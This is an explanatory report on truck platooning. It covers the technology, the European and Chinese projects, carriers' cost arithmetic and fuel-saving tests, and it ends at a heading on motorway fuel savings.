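# Truck platooning: what carriers, drivers, unions and regulators want, and its effects on jobs and the law

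## How a truck platoon works

A truck platoon is a line of two or more trucks, linked by radio, that automatically keep a short distance from one another. The truck in front is the lead truck, and any truck behind it is a follower. Engineers in California and Europe have worked on platoons since the 1990s, mainly to save fuel and to fit more vehicles onto a motorway. Chinese companies have recently taken up the idea, largely to move more freight with fewer drivers.

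The word "platoon" covers two arrangements. In a driver-in-every-truck platoon, a licensed driver in each truck watches the road and normally steers while the automation controls speed. In a one-driver platoon, which Chinese companies call "1+N", a person drives the lead truck and the followers drive themselves. *V2 Platooning use cases, scenario definition and Platooning Levels* (Willemsen, Schmeitz and colleagues, 2022) describes both forms for ENSEMBLE, a European project in which rival truck makers agreed on a common system. The makers built and drove the version with a driver in every truck, but they only described the one-driver version, because some of the self-driving technology it needed was not ready.

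### Cruise control with a radio

Ordinary cruise control keeps a truck at a set speed. Adaptive cruise control, which many trucks already have, also maintains a gap to the vehicle ahead. A radar at the front measures the distance to that vehicle and how fast the distance is changing, and a controller adjusts the engine and brakes to maintain the gap.

A truck that follows by radar reacts late. When the driver ahead presses the brake pedal, the brakes take a moment to engage and the truck takes a moment to slow. The truck behind starts to brake only after its radar registers the change, which adds a further delay. In a line of several trucks these delays add up, so light braking at the front can become hard braking at the back. Engineers call a line "string stable" when such disturbances do not grow as they travel backwards.

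The vehicle-to-vehicle link removes most of the delay. Each truck broadcasts the deceleration it is demanding from its brakes before it has slowed, and the truck behind can start braking when it receives the message. The trucks still use radar to check the radio messages and to detect cars, most of which have no such link. Nowakowski, Shladover and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) for Truck Platooning*, call this combination of radar and radio cooperative adaptive cruise control. They reserve "platoon" for trucks that also steer themselves and call a line of trucks steered by their drivers a "string". Most later writers use "platoon" for both.

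### The gap, in seconds and metres

Engineers usually give the gap as the time the follower's front bumper takes to reach the point that the rear of the truck ahead has just left. Multiplying this time by the speed gives the distance, so at 80 km/h a one-second gap is 22.2 metres.

| Time gap | Distance at 80 km/h | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 7 m | Shortest gap ENSEMBLE foresaw for a one-driver platoon |
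| 0.5 s | 11 m | A gap ENSEMBLE's engineers thought possible once no driver serves as backup |
| 0.8 s | 18 m | ENSEMBLE's first design with a driver in every truck, later dropped |
| 1.2 s | 27 m | Longest gap ENSEMBLE foresaw for a one-driver platoon in dry weather |
| 1.5 s | 33 m | ENSEMBLE's final design with a driver in every truck |

A system that keeps a constant time gap between trucks lets the distance grow as speed rises, as a careful driver would. Many early platoons kept a constant distance instead. According to Nowakowski and colleagues, every follower then needs data from the lead truck, and an interruption of the radio link matters more. Tests in California used gaps as short as 3 to 6 metres. At that range the driver of a following truck can see little except the trailer in front, so the steering has to be automatic too. Other traffic can hardly pass between the trucks, which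 is why the Californian researchers thought such platoons would need their own lanes.

The 0.8-second design failed because it made the driver responsible for safety but left very little time to react. A preliminary safety analysis put it in the most demanding class of ISO 26262, the car industry's safety standard. In simulator tests for Japan's Energy ITS project, drivers following 10 metres behind another truck at 80 km/h could not step in fast enough to prevent a collision when the truck ahead braked hard. ENSEMBLE therefore widened the minimum gap to between 1.4 and 1.6 seconds, depending on the make of truck, which is what adaptive cruise control already offers. The gap has to be this long because a human driver is the backup. A driverless follower could keep a shorter gap, but only if each truck can reliably estimate how hard it and the truck ahead can brake, which Willemsen and colleagues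 still considered an unsolved problem.

The gap between trucks matters because it affects how much air resistance they meet. A truck at motorway speed burns much of its fuel pushing air aside, and it leaves a wake of low-pressure air that moves forward behind the trailer. A truck following inside that wake meets less resistance. The leader also gains a little, because the low pressure behind its trailer pulls it backwards and a truck close behind raises that pressure. Nowakowski and colleagues note that the lead truck saves least and the middle trucks most. These savings shrink as the gap grows. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the summary of ENSEMBLE's results on CORDIS, the EU's research portal, reports no fuel saving for the project's platoons with 1.5-second gaps, because trucks on ordinary roads already drive about that close.

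### One trip, from forming up to splitting

Three trucks on the same motorway, each with a driver, have to find one another before they can form a platoon. Nowakowski and colleagues describe three ways this can happen. The trucks may meet by chance, when one equipped truck comes up behind another. A system may match trucks that are already near each other, advising the one in front to slow down and the one behind to speed up. Or a planner may match them by route and departure time before they set out, which Nowakowski and colleagues thought would be difficult because city traffic is unpredictable. In ENSEMBLE's scheme, a matching service sends the trucks a meeting place and time, a suggested order, a suggested place to separate and a digital ticket that they use to recognise each other.

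The order of the trucks matters. Putting the truck with the weakest brakes in front makes it less likely that a follower will run into it. Putting a truck with a weak engine in front keeps it from pulling away from the others on hills. The leader saves the least fuel, so the followers' owners may have to pay the leader's owner for leading.

To link up, the second truck drives behind the first in the same lane, with no other vehicle between them. Its radar tracks the trailer ahead, and the two trucks are within radio range (about 300 metres for the short-range link that the Californian team used). The second truck sends a request to join, which the truck ahead accepts automatically. The two then open a secured channel, and the second truck closes up to the chosen gap. The third truck repeats the procedure behind the second. ENSEMBLE planned for platoons of up to seven trucks, though a road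 authority may allow fewer.

For most of the trip, the drivers steer and watch the traffic while the system holds a steady gap. Trucks of different makes have different top speeds, so the system has to keep the platoon together. In an example from Willemsen and colleagues, the lead truck can do 89.9 km/h and the second only 85, so the lead driver's display shows 85 as the platoon's limit. If a gap then opens in front of the second truck, the display drops to 83 until that truck has caught up. Near a bridge, the road operator can transmit an instruction to spread out, and in ENSEMBLE's design the drivers then set the larger gap themselves.

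The most common disturbance a platoon meets is a cut-in, such as when a car heading for an exit pulls in between the first and second trucks. The second truck uses its own sensors to fall back to a safe distance from the car, and the third falls back with it. Ladino, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Platform Simulation Architecture with application to truck platooning impact assessment*, simulated a car cutting in behind the lead truck, and all the followers slowed and then sped up again to restore the formation. If the car leaves quickly, the trucks close the gap. If it stays, ENSEMBLE left the next step to each manufacturer. The Californian design split the platoon in two, with the truck behind the car leading its own short string at an ordinary cruise-control gap until it could rejoin.

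If the lead driver brakes hard, the followers receive a message by radio and can start braking earlier than they would without it. ENSEMBLE treated any braking demand above 4 metres per second squared as an emergency. The platooning system itself can brake the followers at up to 3.5 metres per second squared, and it warns their drivers if it calculates a risk of collision. Stronger braking has to come from the driver or from the truck's separate automatic emergency brake, which in the basic design still acts on its own sensors.

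Radio messages also get lost, and when too many do, the driver gets a warning and the truck drops out of the link and widens its gap. Nowakowski and colleagues insist that a truck whose driver has switched the system off keep transmitting, because the truck behind still depends on its broadcasts. When the driver of the middle truck wants to leave the platoon, the driver signals, the line divides briefly, the truck changes lane, and the third truck closes up behind the first.

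Willemsen and colleagues describe a platoon with nobody in the following trucks. It forms at a standstill in a transfer hub, a yard beside the motorway, and dissolves at another hub. The lead driver is in effect driving one very long truck, and the followers must manage lane changes, slip roads, roadworks and toll gates by themselves. If another vehicle cuts in between the trucks and stays there, a follower designed only to follow may not be able to carry on alone. It would have to make for the nearest parking area, or failing that the hard shoulder, or in the worst case stop in its lane. A remote operator might also take over.

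### Automation levels and empty seats

Engineers grade automated driving on a scale from the standards body SAE, explained in *A Survey of Autonomous Driving* (Yurtsever, Lambert and colleagues, 2020). At Level 0 the driver does everything. A Level 1 system helps with either speed or steering, as adaptive cruise control does, with or without a radio link. A Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must supervise constantly. At Level 3 the driver may attend to other things but must take over promptly when an alert sounds. A Level 4 system needs no human attention within set conditions, such as particular roads or weather, and must bring the vehicle to a safe stop if it leaves them. A Level 5 system would work anywhere.

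The scale grades one vehicle at a time, so it fits platoons poorly. China Daily's *Inner Mongolia's first cross-regional road test completes* (2025) describes a 98-kilometre run by the Chinese developer KargoBot in which a driver in a Level 2 lead truck guided a Level 4 follower. A Level 4 rating can also overstate what a follower can do on its own. ENSEMBLE's followers would need no driver as long as they had a truck to follow, but might not qualify as Level 4 without one.

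A driverless truck travelling alone has no human driver ahead to follow, so its own software must choose lanes and deal with roadworks. *Rationale Behind Human-Led Autonomous Truck Platooning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) dates the first commercial service of this kind on public roads to 2025, when the American company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston. The paper treats the one-driver platoon as a step towards such trucks, since a follower could later learn to run alone.

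Reports often use "driverless" for two stages of permission without distinguishing them. In the first, the driver's seat is empty, but a safety operator (a person ready to intervene) may still ride elsewhere in the truck. In the second, nobody is aboard. When Japan's ministries ran a platoon on the Shin-Tomei Expressway in February 2021 with no drivers in the following trucks, staff still sat in the passenger seats. In January 2025 the Chinese developer Pony.ai received a permit for following trucks with an empty driver's seat. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai approved for autonomous truck platooning test with empty driver's seat* (2025) presents fully driverless following trucks as something the company still aimed for, but the headline of Xinhua's *Chinese firm launches expressway unmanned truck platoon self-driving testing* (2025), on the same permit, suggests the trucks were already empty. A carrier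 must still pay a safety operator who rides in the passenger seat, so it saves on labour only when nobody is aboard.

Nearly every dispute about platooning depends on whether each truck has a driver or one driver handles the whole platoon. With a driver in every truck, no driving jobs are lost and European law already permits ENSEMBLE's version, but the gains are mostly in safety and road capacity, which do little for the carrier buying the equipment. With one driver, the wage saving gives carriers a direct business case, according to CORDIS, but European rules on following distance, alert drivers, and driving and rest times would have to change. Regulators can learn little about the safety of empty cabs from platoons with a driver in every truck, and union objections to empty cabs don't apply to those platoons.

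### From California to Ordos

California PATH, a research programme at the University of California, Berkeley, developed much of the early technology around the National Automated Highway Systems Consortium of 1994 to 1997, assuming that platoons would have their own lanes. Meanwhile, Europe's CHAUFFEUR projects tried linking trucks with an "electronic tow-bar". The ideal was already a lead truck driven by a human, with automated trucks following it.

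SARTRE (Safe Road Trains for the Environment, 2009 to 2012), led by the British firm Ricardo with Volvo's participation, brought platooning into ordinary traffic. A professional driver in a truck led a line of trucks and cars, whose drivers could do other things but had to remain available. In the European Truck Platooning Challenge of 2016, six makers sent platoons from several cities to the Netherlands. The ENSEMBLE project ran from 2018 to March 2022 with €20 million from the European Union. TNO's *Safer European roads thanks to breakthrough in truck platooning* (2021) reports that trucks from seven makers drove in one platoon for the first time in September 2021, as part of the project. In the United States, the platooning company Peloton closed that same year.

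Companies in China then began to adopt one-driver platoons. Beijing approved platoon tests by Pony.ai and KargoBot in May 2024, and by September the Ordos Group in Inner Mongolia had received 100 trucks that can follow a manned lead truck, according to China Daily's *Ordos celebrates delivery of largest new energy L4 autonomous trucks* (2024). But in Xinhua's *From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment* (2026), an engineer at a large truck maker says that intelligent systems mainly assist a driver on long highway routes, while trucks drive themselves in closed sites such as ports and mines.

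In truck platooning, developers have their investment at stake, carriers their profit margins, drivers their pay and working conditions, unions the number of driving jobs, and road authorities the safety of other road users.

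## The developers' case for one driver leading driverless trucks

KargoBot first experimented with trucks that drove alone. Its chief executive, Wei Junqing, told reporters in September 2026 that the company then ran into problems in industrial freight that have little to do with driving. In *无人货卡公司也要学物流的生意经*, written for the Chinese business site Jiemian, 周 (2026) gives Wei's examples: drivers have to scan a code to pay tolls on national roads, police may stop a truck to check its weight, and the potholes and standing water on mine roads change with the weather. KargoBot kept one person in the lead truck to deal with such problems and let the followers drive themselves.

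Lu and colleagues at the University of New Brunswick in Canada make a more general case for a human driver in the lead truck. They argue that self-driving software handles common situations well but rare ones badly, because no set of training data covers every odd roadworks layout or piece of fallen cargo. Winter makes this worse because snow hides lane markings and scatters the laser pulses that many automated trucks use to measure distance, and black ice looks like dry road. An experienced driver can judge the texture of the snow and how the wind is moving it, which is hard to program. On remote roads the maps may be out of date, the phone signal weak and the nearest help hours away.

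Lu and colleagues also point out that a driverless truck that stops on the hard shoulder because it cannot handle a situation is a danger to other traffic. In a platoon, a professional driver is already there and can decide what to do.

The lead truck also makes the followers' task easier. Its driver has already chosen the lane and slowed for any roadworks, and the truck can send this information by radio, so the followers have fewer decisions to make. Followers rely on this information to varying degrees. According to 周, KargoBot's followers assess the road and steer for themselves rather than simply tracing the leader's path.

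Lu and colleagues add that other road users may accept driverless trucks more readily, and labour groups may resist them less, if a professional driver leads them. They offer no evidence for either claim.

Wang Ke, KargoBot's vice-president for technology strategy, told Jiemian that a truck is first of all a tool of production. Car buyers may pay for a more relaxing drive, but carriers want to save on wages, which requires cabs without drivers.

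Trucks on the coal routes of northern China already travel in large groups, and KargoBot's platoons grew out of that practice, Wei says in 网易's *对话韦峻青* (2026), an interview on the Chinese portal NetEase. He was responding to people in the industry who suspected that the company chose platoons because its technology was too weak for anything else. Freight volume matters a great deal because it determines how long a follower waits for a leader. Some routes from coal mines to power stations in Inner Mongolia need about 400 trucks a day, which is one every three or four minutes when spread over 24 hours, so a follower rarely has to wait. On a route between Guangzhou and Suzhou that Wei's team once studied, even a leading logistics company sent only two or three trucks a day in each direction, so a follower might wait eight hours or more.

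### What 53 crashes can show

Lu and colleagues begin their case with safety. They used official investigations and news reports to compile a list of 53 major truck crashes in North America between 2021 and 2026. They attribute 31 of them (58.5%) to the truck driver and 13 (24.5%) to other vehicles, such as cars that crossed the centre line. Mechanical faults and bad weather each account for less than 10%. The drivers' errors include fatigue, following too closely, driving too fast for ice or rain, drink-driving and running stop signs. In Alabama in June 2021, for example, a truck driver failed to react to stopped traffic on an interstate highway.

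The collection shows that severe crashes happen in many ways, and that some involve lapses of attention that an automatic system might have caught. It cannot show what share of all truck crashes drivers cause, because news media favour spectacular crashes and Lu and colleagues then made their own selection. Even if the 53 crashes were a random sample, the 58.5% share would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The collection also does not record how far trucks drove without crashing, so it cannot be used to calculate a crash rate to compare with that of automated trucks.

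Some of Lu and colleagues' classifications are questionable. They put a tunnel fire in Wyoming under truck drivers' inexperience and poor judgment, although they say it began when a pickup lost control on a wet or icy road. They present a rollover in British Columbia as a case of illegal overtaking, but the news item they cite has "brake failure" in its headline.

If tired or speeding drivers cause most severe crashes, a human-led platoon still carries that risk, because its one driver can also tire or speed, now with several heavy trucks following. Developers can reply that a platoon of six trucks needs one alert driver instead of six, so a carrier can pick its best, and that the lead truck can have driver assistance, such as the Level 2 systems KargoBot's lead drivers use. Crashes of ordinary trucks cannot show whether replacing six drivers with one makes the road safer.

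### Dividing one wage among several trucks

A platoon with one driver in the lead truck and N driverless followers needs one driver instead of N + 1, so the carrier saves N/(N + 1) of its driver costs. China Daily's *Experts eye future of autonomous trunking logistics* (2025) reports Wei's claim that KargoBot's platoons could cut labour costs by "up to 83 percent". That is 5/6, the saving with five followers, the most that KargoBot currently puts behind one leader.

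Drivers are only part of the cost of moving freight, however. In *从“一台台训练”到近百台运营，卡尔动力：无人重卡的下一关是规模化复制* (刘, 2026), a report for China's National Business Daily, Wei divides the traditional cost into 30% tolls, 30% energy, 20% drivers, 10% maintenance and 10% depreciation. The last column of the table uses his 20% figure for drivers.

| Followers | Driver cost per truck | Driver cost saved | Total freight cost saved |
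|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 67% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 75% | 15% |
| 4 | 1/5 | 80% | 16% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 83% | 16.7% |

The first follower saves 10% of the total cost, and the next four add less than 7 percentage points between them. Removing every driver would save at most 20%. The savings in the table also depend on the lead driver earning no more than before and the carrier hiring nobody else. Paying the lead driver 20% extra for the added responsibility would reduce the saving on drivers in a two-truck platoon from 50% to 40%. Remote supervisors and mobile repair crews would reduce it further.

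*Pony.ai Announces Gen-4 Autonomous Truck Lineup* (2025), a company press release, projects that one human-driven truck leading four driverless ones will cost 29% less per kilometre than traditional freight. This looks modest beside KargoBot's 83% because having four driverless followers saves 80% of the driver cost but leaves each truck's toll, energy and wear costs.

With Wei's cost shares, four followers would save only 16%, so Pony.ai's projected 29% would need another source of savings. If the whole 29% came from drivers' wages, those wages would have to make up about 36% of the original cost. Part of the difference may come from switching fuels. The first two models in Pony.ai's new range are battery-electric, and the company projects that each truck will emit about 60 tonnes less carbon a year. Close following could hardly save that much, so the comparison is probably with diesel trucks,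 and an electric truck with its own driver would achieve some of the same saving. Sensors and computers add to the cost. Pony.ai gave no breakdown of the 29% figure, saying only that it rests on "current trial scenarios".

The same press release projects that the profit margin will rise by 195%. This sounds enormous, but it depends mostly on how small the margin is at the start. Let m be the share of the price that the carrier keeps as profit, so that its costs are 1 − m. If the price stays the same and costs fall by 29%, the new margin is 1 − 0.71(1 − m). A rise of 195% makes the new margin 2.95m. Setting the two equal gives

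2.95m = 0.29 + 0.71m, so m ≈ 0.13.

Pony.ai's projection therefore implies a margin of about 13% before platooning and 38% after it. If a carrier started at 5%, its margin would grow more than sixfold from the same cost saving. These figures assume that customers keep paying the old price. If competition pushed the price down by 10%, the carrier that started at 13% would have a margin of about 31%.

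The company has since made a similar projection for the T9, an electric truck it developed with the state-owned car maker GAC. It expects the cost per tonne-kilometre to fall by 30% and the truck to use 10% less energy than a traditional one (雷, 2026, *小马智行联合广汽全球首发L4级无人重卡，自动驾驶货运物流商业化出海再提速*). Part of the energy saving comes from the truck's streamlined shape, which would save just as much outside a platoon.

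KargoBot says it has measured its own gains in service. Li Xiaoxiao, its chief operating officer, told the National Business Daily that platoons improve gross profit by 10% to 18% over human-driven trucks, with depreciation, repairs and insurance included. If that means 10 to 18 percentage points of revenue, the lower end is close to what one follower should save, but the upper end exceeds what five followers could save on drivers alone. If it means that gross profit itself grows by 10% to 18%, a carrier's 13% margin would rise only to 14% or 15%.

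The cost of the equipment has fallen quickly. Wei told 网易 that the self-driving kit on KargoBot's first prototype cost 200,000 to 300,000 yuan and that one now costs about 100,000. He hopes customers on some mature routes will recover the extra cost in six to nine months, which implies a saving of roughly 11,000 to 17,000 yuan a month for each equipped truck. He said customers care about how much the truck saves them, not how much the developer spent on research. KargoBot and its investors still have to recover the research costs.

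The idea is worth most where drivers' wages are highest. He Xing, who runs Pony.ai's truck business, says in AsiaOne's *China's Pony.ai unveils latest robotruck model as it targets European sales* (2026) that the company is looking for markets with expensive labour or a severe driver shortage, and names Europe as one. If drivers made up 40% of the cost of freight instead of 20%, every figure in the last column of the table would double.

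### What was running in late 2026

KargoBot's showcase is Qipanjing, in the far west of Ordos, where its trucks carry coal ash and other bulk goods between coal plants and power stations. When 周 visited on 22 September, the typical platoon had two trucks, with a driver in the first and nobody in the second, which followed about 20 metres behind. At 80 km/h that would be a gap of 0.9 seconds, well under the minimum that ENSEMBLE settled on for platoons with a driver in every truck. In the yard the two trucks loaded and crossed the weighbridge in turn, and the driverless one moved back and forth to spread the ash evenly in its trailer.

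For a press ride on the same day, KargoBot instead put safety operators in the driver's seats of the following trucks. 光锥智能's *人类司机不够，无人重卡来凑* (2026) explains that those seats are empty in commercial service. It describes a trip of more than 100 kilometres, mostly on expressways but also through traffic lights, a toll station and narrow junctions, during which nobody had to take over. The outlet adds that one such trip does not prove the system safe. KargoBot claims that its platoons have had no at-fault accidents.

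KargoBot's routes are mostly short and carry a lot of freight. One runs 50 kilometres from a coal mine to a power plant and carries more than a million tonnes a year (Gabriella, 2024, *KargoBot launches L4 autonomous truck convoy on key Ordos freight route*). The company has since extended its operations to Shaanxi, Shanxi, Gansu and Xinjiang, where the roads and cargo are similar, although permits generally do not carry over from one province to another.

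The size of KargoBot's fleet is harder to establish. Dou (2026), in *Chinese Robotruck Startup KargoBot Bags Over USD100 Million in Latest Fundraiser*, reported in March that the company was operating over 400 autonomous trucks, planned to deploy 1,000 during 2026 and hoped for 10,000 within a few years. 钛媒体's *卡尔动力完成股改* (2026) also gives a figure of over 400 for April. In September, however, KargoBot told the National Business Daily that it had close to 100 Level 4 trucks in operation.

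The two figures may count different things. A lead truck with Level 2 assistance is not a Level 4 truck, so the smaller figure may leave out the leaders. But 100 followers in two-truck platoons need only 100 leaders, for a total of 200 trucks. The other 200 would have to be test vehicles or trucks that still have someone on board. In November Wei told 网易 that one or two hundred driverless trucks were running every day on some routes, which would be rapid growth since September.

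These figures are all far below 1,000, and with a few weeks of the year left, the plan for 2026 appears to have been missed by a wide margin. Zhang Na, who heads KargoBot's platoon business, told 刘 that growing from a hundred trucks to a thousand depends mostly on repairs, maintenance and dispatching, and less on new technology.

Dou also gives KargoBot's total distance as 3,500 kilometres, which must be an error, because that would be less than 9 kilometres for each of the 400 trucks. China Daily reported the company's own total as more than 20 million kilometres in May 2025, and Gabriella had reported more than 6 million a year earlier. The intended figure may be 35 million, which would fit that trend. Chinese counts large numbers in units of ten thousand, so a translator who dropped the unit would turn 35 million into 3,500.

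Every truck probably had someone in the cab for most of that distance. In 钛媒体's *卡尔动力王珂：以真实无人大规模运营加速L4 Robotruck的网络效应显现* (2026), published in early December, KargoBot claims to have run a truly driverless commercial service on public trunk roads for more than 500 days, covering over 10,000 kilometres a day. If the true figure is only slightly above 500 days, the service began around July 2025, after the company had logged its 20 million kilometres. The driverless total would then be about 5 million kilometres. Divided among 100 trucks, 10,000 kilometres a day is 100 kilometres each, or one return trip on a route like the one from the mine to the power plant.

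Pony.ai has a larger and more varied truck business, but platoons are a smaller part of it. AsiaOne reports that the company has a couple of hundred Level 4 trucks, some with nobody aboard and others with safety drivers, which is about the fleet size Pony.ai had already announced in November 2025. *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026) announces permits for platoons on two expressways between Beijing and Tianjin, with a safety operator in the lead truck and no driver in the trucks behind. Pony.ai is also testing platoons in north-western China.

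Pony.ai planned to begin deploying its fourth-generation trucks in 2026. In August, Ma (2026) reported in *Pony.ai’s autonomous-driving distance tops 100m km as China scales up L4 commercialization* that the trucks had entered mass production and would begin commercial service within months. Pony.ai confirmed in its results of 18 November, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (小马智行, 2026), that production had started on schedule. It was placing trucks at Jiangmen and at Mawan port in Shenzhen, but had not yet started the regular commercial service it planned there. It did not specify the generation of these trucks.

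Pony.ai met its production target, but deployment had barely begun, and it was at ports rather than in long platoons on motorways. 杨 (2026) reports in *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* that truck revenue was 120 million yuan in the third quarter, up 76.3% from a year earlier. The figure covers all of Pony.ai's freight work, so it does not confirm the projected saving from one driver leading four trucks. The company now plans to deploy 500 to 1,000 trucks over two to three years.

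### Why pay a leader at all?

A follower has to cope by itself when another vehicle cuts in or radio contact is lost, and KargoBot's followers also handle junctions and move around loading yards. A truck that can do all this is close to driving alone, and once it can drive alone, the lead driver is an avoidable expense. By Wei's cost shares, the driver accounts for 10% of total freight cost in a two-truck platoon and 3.3% in a platoon with five followers.

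American developers have gone straight to driverless trucks that travel alone. Lu and colleagues report that Aurora added a second route, between Fort Worth and El Paso, to its Dallas–Houston service after 100,000 driverless miles. According to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026), Aurora had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026, and the carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 trucks with its system. Aurora has since released a second-generation truck, and production should rise to 1,000 next year. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Aurora expected its 2027 revenue to be 150% above its late-2026 level.

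Kodiak, another American developer, is less far along on highways. It already uses driverless trucks to carry sand for oil wells in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. In September, its trucks were completing trips on the highway between Dallas and Houston without the safety observer taking control, and the company planned to remove the observer by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026). In Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), the company put its safety case at 93% complete. A safety case is the structured argument that the trucks are safe enough to run without the observer. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Lines Up Fleets for Driverless Trucking* (2026) then reported an agreement for 75 trucks. As of 1 December, Kodiak was nearing its driverless highway debut, according to Fisher's *Inside Kodiak AI’s push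 toward driverless long-haul freight* (2026).

Aurora's service is strong evidence that trucks don't need a human leader on every kind of road, but it doesn't show that they can do without one everywhere. Lu and colleagues note that most driverless services keep to well-mapped highways with fairly predictable traffic, and Texas has far less snow than Canada or Inner Mongolia. Kodiak's sand trucks are more comparable to KargoBot's, since both haul bulk cargo for industry on rough roads. But Lu and colleagues call a later Aurora contract the first to move such sand autonomously on public roads, which implies that Kodiak's trucks had been running off public roads, away from toll booths and police checks.

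The lead driver's need for rest also limits how long a platoon can run each day. Aurora expects the trucks it is supplying to the sand hauler Detmar to work more than 20 hours a day, and it has tested a 1,000-mile route that no single driver could legally complete without a long rest. A platoon on such a route would have to stop while its driver rests or pick up a fresh driver on the way. This hardly matters on a 50-kilometre coal run, because the carrier can change drivers at the yard.

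KargoBot's best reply is the distance its trucks have covered. At 10,000 kilometres a day, they would match Aurora's 440,000 miles (about 700,000 kilometres) in ten weeks. KargoBot's figure is a company claim and may include the lead trucks' kilometres. Even if half the distance belongs to lead trucks, its driverless trucks have gone several times as far as Aurora's had by June. Wei told NetEase that platoons are the only way to reach large-scale use. Aurora's order book makes that doubtful, but platoons do seem to have moved more freight in driverless trucks, and sooner.

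Cao Xudong, chief executive of the Chinese self-driving company Momenta, plans to start with trucks carrying coal and ore on quiet roads in 2027. He leaves fast long-distance freight until last because he considers its technology, business and regulation all difficult.

### Letting the followers drive alone

If followers can later run alone, as Lu and colleagues expect, the carrier will not always have to pay a lead driver. The same software perceives the road, plans a path and controls the truck whether it is following or driving alone. Platooning lets the software learn motorway driving in simpler conditions, with a human nearby. When the developer is satisfied, it can release the truck from the platoon, and the carrier can keep using it. A truck that could only follow would lose its value once single driverless trucks became cheaper.

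KargoBot's plans fit this account. Its products are divided into platoons, single Level 4 trucks and a carrier with no cab. The carrier has about 25% more cargo space and can take 10% more weight. China does not yet allow vehicles without cabs on public roads, so for now the carrier works in places such as steelworks and car factories. Sun Liang, a senior vice-president, told Jiemian that such vehicles might eventually join platoons on the open road.

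A driverless follower gets little practice at the tasks left to the lead driver. If the lead driver sees debris and changes lanes, the follower mostly detects a truck ahead changing lanes. Millions of kilometres of following can show that it copes with cut-ins and hard braking, but they are much weaker evidence that it would have spotted the debris if it had been in front. A developer could get some of the missing evidence by running the same software in the lead truck, without letting it steer, and comparing its choices with the driver's.

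The leader's other duties, such as scanning a code to pay a toll or letting a police officer check the load, may be harder to replace. Replacing them takes more than better software. It requires electronic tolls and an agreed procedure for inspecting a truck with nobody in it, both of which depend on road operators and police.

The incentive to let the following trucks run without a lead driver is greatest in short platoons. With five followers, removing the lead driver saves only another 3.3% of the freight cost, and a carrier might gladly pay that to keep a person with the trucks. In the two-truck platoons that KargoBot usually runs, it would save another 10%, as much as the company saved by removing the driver from the second truck.

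## Whether platoons pay for carriers

A platoon with a driver in every truck saves no wages, so a carrier that buys the equipment must recover the cost mainly through fuel savings. Fuel bills are large enough to make this attractive. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Truck Platooning Convoys Make First Trip Across Europe, Saving Diesel Fuel* (2016) puts them at $80,000 to $100,000 a year for each driver, and carriers' profit margins at 2% or 3%. Cutting such a carrier's total costs by 2% would roughly double its profit.

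A carrier would find it hard to cut its operating costs by 2% through fuel savings alone. *Platooning as a Service (PlaaS)* (Bhosale, Roychowdhury and Abraham, 2026) puts fuel at about 30% of operating costs. At that share, the carrier would have to save 6.7% of its fuel across all the kilometres its trucks drive, including those driven alone or at the front of a platoon.

British carriers had slightly lower requirements. National Highways' *HelmUK final report* (2022) describes Britain's first road trial of platooning, which ran from 2017 to 2022 with the carrier DHL and the truck maker DAF among the partners. The team also asked carriers what would persuade them to buy, and most wanted a fuel saving of at least 5%. Only 14%, mostly large fleets, would consider investing for a saving of 2% to 5%, and the large fleets would need their money back within two or three years.

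Carriers also want each driver to get more work done, but platoons of this kind do little to help with that. Some people in the industry asked whether the hours a driver spends following could count only partly towards the legal driving limit. The trial did not support this, because drivers' workload rose slightly in the platoon. Platooning could also make trucks less punctual, since a truck that waits for a partner leaves later. Carriers told National Highways that they feared idle trucks, crowded depots and less reliable journey times.

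Safety is a better selling point. The Freight Transport Association, whose members run more than 200,000 trucks in Britain, welcomed the possible fuel savings but wanted proof that platoons were safe, according to TransportXtra's *Self driving lorry platoons to be tested on UK roads*. National Highways concluded that linking trucks' brakes by radio would also make them safer at ordinary following distances. A carrier that wants safer trucks could therefore buy the radio link without running them in tight platoons.

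### Fuel savings on test tracks

Canada's National Research Council measured the fuel savings of a three-truck platoon by weighing the auxiliary tanks the trucks ran on. California PATH and Volvo had equipped the trucks, and a fourth truck ran separately as a control. Transport Canada's *Fuel Economy Testing of a Three-Vehicle Truck Platooning System* reports that the platoon as a whole used 5.2% to 7.8% less fuel at gaps of 17 to 43 metres.

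The three trucks shared this saving unequally. The leader saved around 1% in some tests with the trucks 17 metres apart, and nothing measurable at 26 metres or more. The last truck saved about 3 percentage points more than the middle one. If the leader saved nothing and the average was 5.2%, the middle truck must have saved about 6% and the last about 9%.

With standard trailers, widening the gap from 22 to 43 metres made no significant difference to the fuel saved. Many trucks already drive 43 metres apart without any radio link. At the shortest gap tested, platooning and aerodynamic trailer attachments together saved 14.2%. At least 6 percentage points of that must have come from the attachments, which a carrier can use without platooning.

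Tests in the United States gave similar results. In 2014 the National Renewable Energy Laboratory tested two trucks with equipment from Peloton, a Californian start-up, on a track in Texas. At 89 km/h, the pair used 6.4% less fuel with a 9-metre gap and still saved more than 5% at 23 metres. Auburn University in Alabama led a federal project on two-truck platoons, alongside PATH's project on three-truck platoons. *Truck Platooning* (2021), an evaluation for the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), concludes that both projects showed platooning to be a workable way to save fuel. The American Trucking Associations, the carriers' main American association, helped Auburn study the business case through its research arm, the American Transportation Research Institute, but this did not commit it to recommending platoons.

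Larger reported savings come from much shorter gaps. The European SARTRE project reported savings of up to 7% for the leader and 16% for the follower at 5 metres. The Dutch research institute TNO (2021) cites a 2017 estimate that a platoon saves 6% at 22 metres and 10% at 6.7 metres. At such a short distance, however, a human driver can no longer serve as the backup.

### Fuel savings on the motorway

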